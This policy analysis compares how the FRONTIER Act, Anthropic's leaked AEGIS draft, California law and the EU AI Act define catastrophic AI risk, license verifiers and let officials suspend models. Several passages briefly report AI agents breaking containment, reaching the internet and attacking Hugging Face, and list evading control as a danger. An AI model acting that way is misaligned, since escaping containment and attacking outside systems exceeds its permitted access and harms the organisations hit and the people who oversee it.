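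The bill's text, from the U.S. House of Representatives, limits this power in an odd way. The Under Secretary could not add a harm to the list or change the casualty threshold, and could only raise the amounts of computing power, revenue and spending that bring a developer under the law. Yet the bill also requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. This design protects small companies from an agency that keeps extending its reach, but because the quick procedure can only narrow the law's coverage, widening it would take an act of Congress.

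California's act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department does not have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk". Elected legislators still make the decision, with a yearly reminder from the department, but this process isn't much faster than ordinary legislation.

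The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects, normally within three months. This is much faster than amending the Act, and elected politicians keep a veto. The Commission can't use this power to rewrite the definition of systemic risk, but it can influence how companies read the law. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the Code of Practice treats cybersecurity breaches as reportable, although the Act's wording fits them poorly, and that the Commission plans to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code. The institute finds this wider reading persuasive because it serves the purpose of reporting, but companies can't be sure a court would agree. The Commission can therefore act faster, but the law becomes somewhat less predictable.

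An expiry date forces legislators to return to a question. The FRONTIER Act came from a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. That draft would have overridden certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers opposed the preemption. One of them, Utah's Doug Fiefia, told a December panel that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). By his reasoning, the FRONTIER Act as introduced is worse, because its preemption clause has no expiry date.

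Expiry dates suit some provisions, such as a ban on state laws, better than others, such as a duty to report incidents. States could start legislating again once the ban lapsed, but if the reporting duty lapsed while Congress was deadlocked, companies that disliked it would get their way without persuading anyone.

The fastest method is to leave the standards to private verifiers. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary license "independent verification organizations", which would propose their own tests and explain how they would keep them current. A verifier that found a new capability that invalidated its earlier verdict would have seven days to report it. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of any verifier whose methods had become obsolete.

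A verifier could therefore respond to a new danger within days. But two verifiers might apply different standards to similar models, and the public would see only redacted reports. The bill would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct. A verifier could still lose its licence for approving a model that turned out to be unsafe, which would give it some reason to be careful.

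Verifiers may have few evaluation methods to apply yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework rely on evaluation methods "that do not yet exist".

### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

The verifiers would judge whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The largest developers are those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

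This is an open standard, so it can adapt to new evidence without an amendment. It resembles drug approval, where regulators accept a cancer drug with dangerous side effects if it helps patients enough. But drug regulators have trials that measure benefits and side effects, while a verifier would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened.

The standard also sets no maximum risk. Suppose a model brings $200 billion a year in benefits and has a 5% annual chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion a year, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes even if a $1 million safeguard would cut the chance to 1%. The benefit-risk test wouldn't require that safeguard, though the Under Secretary might require it through the minimum rules for safety frameworks.

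The bill also doesn't restrict which benefits count in the comparison, so a developer could include cheaper software, new medicines and perhaps its own profits. The only harm weighed against these benefits is catastrophic risk as the bill defines it. Job losses, political manipulation and a thousand separate frauds would not count against the model, although the benefits of automating people's jobs could count in its favour.

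The method becomes almost unusable for the worst outcomes. If someone values each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, human extinction costs $80 quadrillion. The model in the example then passes if the annual chance of extinction is one in a million, an expected cost of $80 billion, but fails if the chance is one in 100,000, an expected cost of $800 billion. Verifiers could not tell those two probabilities apart with any existing test, so the result would depend on their prior beliefs about extinction.

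### The Secretary's emergency power

A model that failed this test would not automatically come off the market. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict it only for an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk".

Read literally, that definition requires the risk to be present but doesn't require the harm to be close, because a catastrophic risk is already a "foreseeable and material risk" of a large enough harm. A model that could help someone build a nerve agent next year arguably poses such a risk today. Courts might resist this reading because it would make the word "imminent" add almost nothing, and judges usually assume that a legislature meant each word to have some effect.

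The Secretary could first issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without advance notice to the developer if there was no time for it. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on new findings.

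During the provisional stage, a developer could ask a court to review the order only on constitutional grounds. It could therefore lose a product for up to 45 days before a judge considered whether the evidence was good enough. A court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to ten years in prison.

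The constitutional exception could matter a good deal. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that restricting access to a model would be an administrative "prior restraint", a government block on speech before anyone can hear it. American courts are suspicious of such restraints and usually expect a judge to review them promptly.

The bill would also bar every federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. This limit responds to an episode in June 2026. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, export controls led Anthropic to halt access to two models on 12 June, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

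Two policy researchers quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* warned that unexplained orders of this kind would make companies delay new models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that other developers had models with similar cyber abilities, so the administration should have applied the restrictions more widely if it considered them necessary. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to publish and explain final orders. But a future administration might still use export controls if it could give a reason other than imminent catastrophe.

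### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft bill, the AEGIS Act, would give a judge the final decision on whether to suspend a model. The Commerce Department would have to request the suspension from the federal district court in Washington, D.C., CNA reported in October.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | AEGIS draft, as reported in October |
|---|---|---|
| Who can suspend a model | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
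| Size of the harm at risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Source of the danger | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; cyberattacks and some serious crimes by a model without human oversight; evading control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; evading control |
| Timing | "Present or impending" risk | "Imminent" risk |
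| Outside evaluators | Government licenses them | They register with the government |

The draft drew angry reactions, which Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had read the bill, found its conditions for blocking a model absurdly demanding. The agency would have to show in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the court would not have to defer to the agency's judgement. The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer.

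Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but accepted that the bar for using it can't be so high that nobody ever does. He added that the threshold came directly from California law.

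California's threshold, though, mainly determines which risks a developer must assess and publish, while the same figure in Anthropic's draft limits when a court can act. Suppose officials had firm evidence that an AI agent was about to shut down a hospital's computers, which would probably kill 20 people and could not plausibly kill more than 40. The emergency provisions in the draft and the FRONTIER Act would not let anyone suspend the model.

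Critics can overstate this problem. Both bills cover the risk of harm above the threshold, so officials would not have to wait until there were more than 50 victims or prove that there would be. Mowshowitz claims the Hugging Face breach would not have triggered anything under these thresholds. But Cimino says the draft requires developers to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, as happened in July.

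The strongest argument for Anthropic's approach is distrust of the executive branch. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, especially on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. But he thinks someone who takes safety seriously could reasonably cut back those two powers, because they are the easiest for a president to use against a company he dislikes. Anthropic has some grounds for this worry, since CNA reports that the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon four months before the June suspension.

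A court order can be quick. As Mowshowitz points out, American workplace safety law lets officials obtain a temporary order against an imminent danger without first notifying the employer. A bill could let a judge halt a model for a few days on modest evidence and require much stronger evidence for a longer suspension. That would protect companies from political pressure while making the first order easier to get.

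The draft's effect on state law is harder to defend. Calvin says it would stop states from suspending a model to protect their citizens from an imminent catastrophe, and would remove some of the general powers state courts use to stop dangerous conduct. States are already invoking those powers. According to thezvi, eight states that are suing OpenAI have asked for a halt to further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist. If Calvin is right, passing the draft could leave Americans with fewer ways to stop a dangerous model than they have now. The FRONTIER Act limits only federal officials' emergency action, and preserves state laws that don't specifically target AI developers.

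Within days, Anthropic promised to revise the draft, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 20 October in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Cimino said that the company would clarify the states' remaining role and that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

### When is a danger imminent?

In ordinary speech, a danger is imminent if the harm is about to happen. That definition works for a flood or a man with a gun, but it works badly for a new AI capability, because the last chance to prevent the harm may come long before the harm itself.

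Suppose a developer plans to publish a model tomorrow for anyone to download, and tests show that it can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. An attack might be a year away, so it would not be imminent in the ordinary sense. But by the time an attacker starts work, thousands of people will have copies, and officials will be unable to retrieve them. A drafter could instead allow officials to act when waiting would remove the last realistic chance to prevent the harm, which in this case means before publication. If the developer offered the same model only through its own service, officials could wait longer because they could still have it switched off.

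This wider meaning is easier to abuse, because an official can nearly always claim that today is the last chance to act, especially when nobody has measured the predicted capability. The claim is much more convincing when an irreversible step is scheduled, such as the publication of a model, than when an official merely expects the next version to be dangerous.

Autonomous agents create the opposite difficulty, because they may cause harm before anyone can complete the procedure. Both bills give an outside evaluator up to 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. OpenAI's agents reached the internet only three days before their main attack on Hugging Face, so an evaluator who recognised the danger immediately but took the full 72 hours would have reported it just as the attack began. In fact, OpenAI noticed nothing for 11 days, so no emergency power would have helped.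 When dangers develop this quickly, a developer's own monitoring and ability to shut down its systems matter more than the legal meaning of "imminent".

### Companies that write their own rules

Companies have good reason to help write these definitions, because their engineers know what the models can do and which tests are practical. Bullock gave Anthropic some credit for proposing a reasonable bill, which he said was more than its rivals had done.

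They also have obvious interests. A company the government has recently shut down will want strong protection from shutdowns, and one that operates in 50 states will want a single set of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that federal preemption would save the government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly people would adopt AI.

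Anthropic wrote in its June framework that Congress should not override state law unless the federal rules at least matched the framework's strongest measures. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, argues that Anthropic's draft is weaker than the framework, and weaker than some state laws on internal use, reporting deadlines and the types of risk covered. If he is right, the draft should not have overridden any state law by Anthropic's own standard. Cimino's explanation is that the draft doesn't include everything the company would like to see in law. That is a normal way to negotiate, but it means outsiders shouldn't treat a company's draft as its view of what would be safe.

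Making companies' influence visible would be a better remedy than excluding them, which would waste what they know. Agencies normally publish the comments they receive on a proposed rule, so anyone can see which company asked for which change. Bills have no equivalent, as the unexplained edits to SB 53 show. A congressional committee could publish the wording companies suggest alongside the wording it adopts, at almost no cost.

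### Where US federal proposals stand

In early December 2026, the United States had no federal statute that defined catastrophic AI risk. Six technology executives signed the White House accord with President Trump in September, but it is voluntary. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as focused largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits. A company that later narrowed the definition of catastrophe in its own policy would break no law.

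Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will still need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 senators to proceed and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house.

Rep. Lori Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Her outline of 19 November would replace the bill's ban on certain state obligations with a federal floor, under which more protective state laws would remain in force. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released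 the full text.

A floor would make the federal definition less decisive. If Congress kept the 50-casualty threshold, a state could still adopt one of 10, and other states could see how well it worked before copying it. Industry groups dislike this because companies would face different rules in different states. A floor would also create disputes over which law is more protective, a problem that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises. For example, a state law might have a lower casualty threshold than the federal one but give companies twice as long to report.

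Several other proposals await the new Congress. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists many of them, including the AI Kill Switch Act and a planned bill from Rep. Ro Khanna that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have drafted their own bill on catastrophic risks. AP found no clear consensus on which core ideas could become law, or on whether federal rules should override state rules. California's first annual recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The current Congress ends two days later, and any bill it has not passed will have to be reintroduced.
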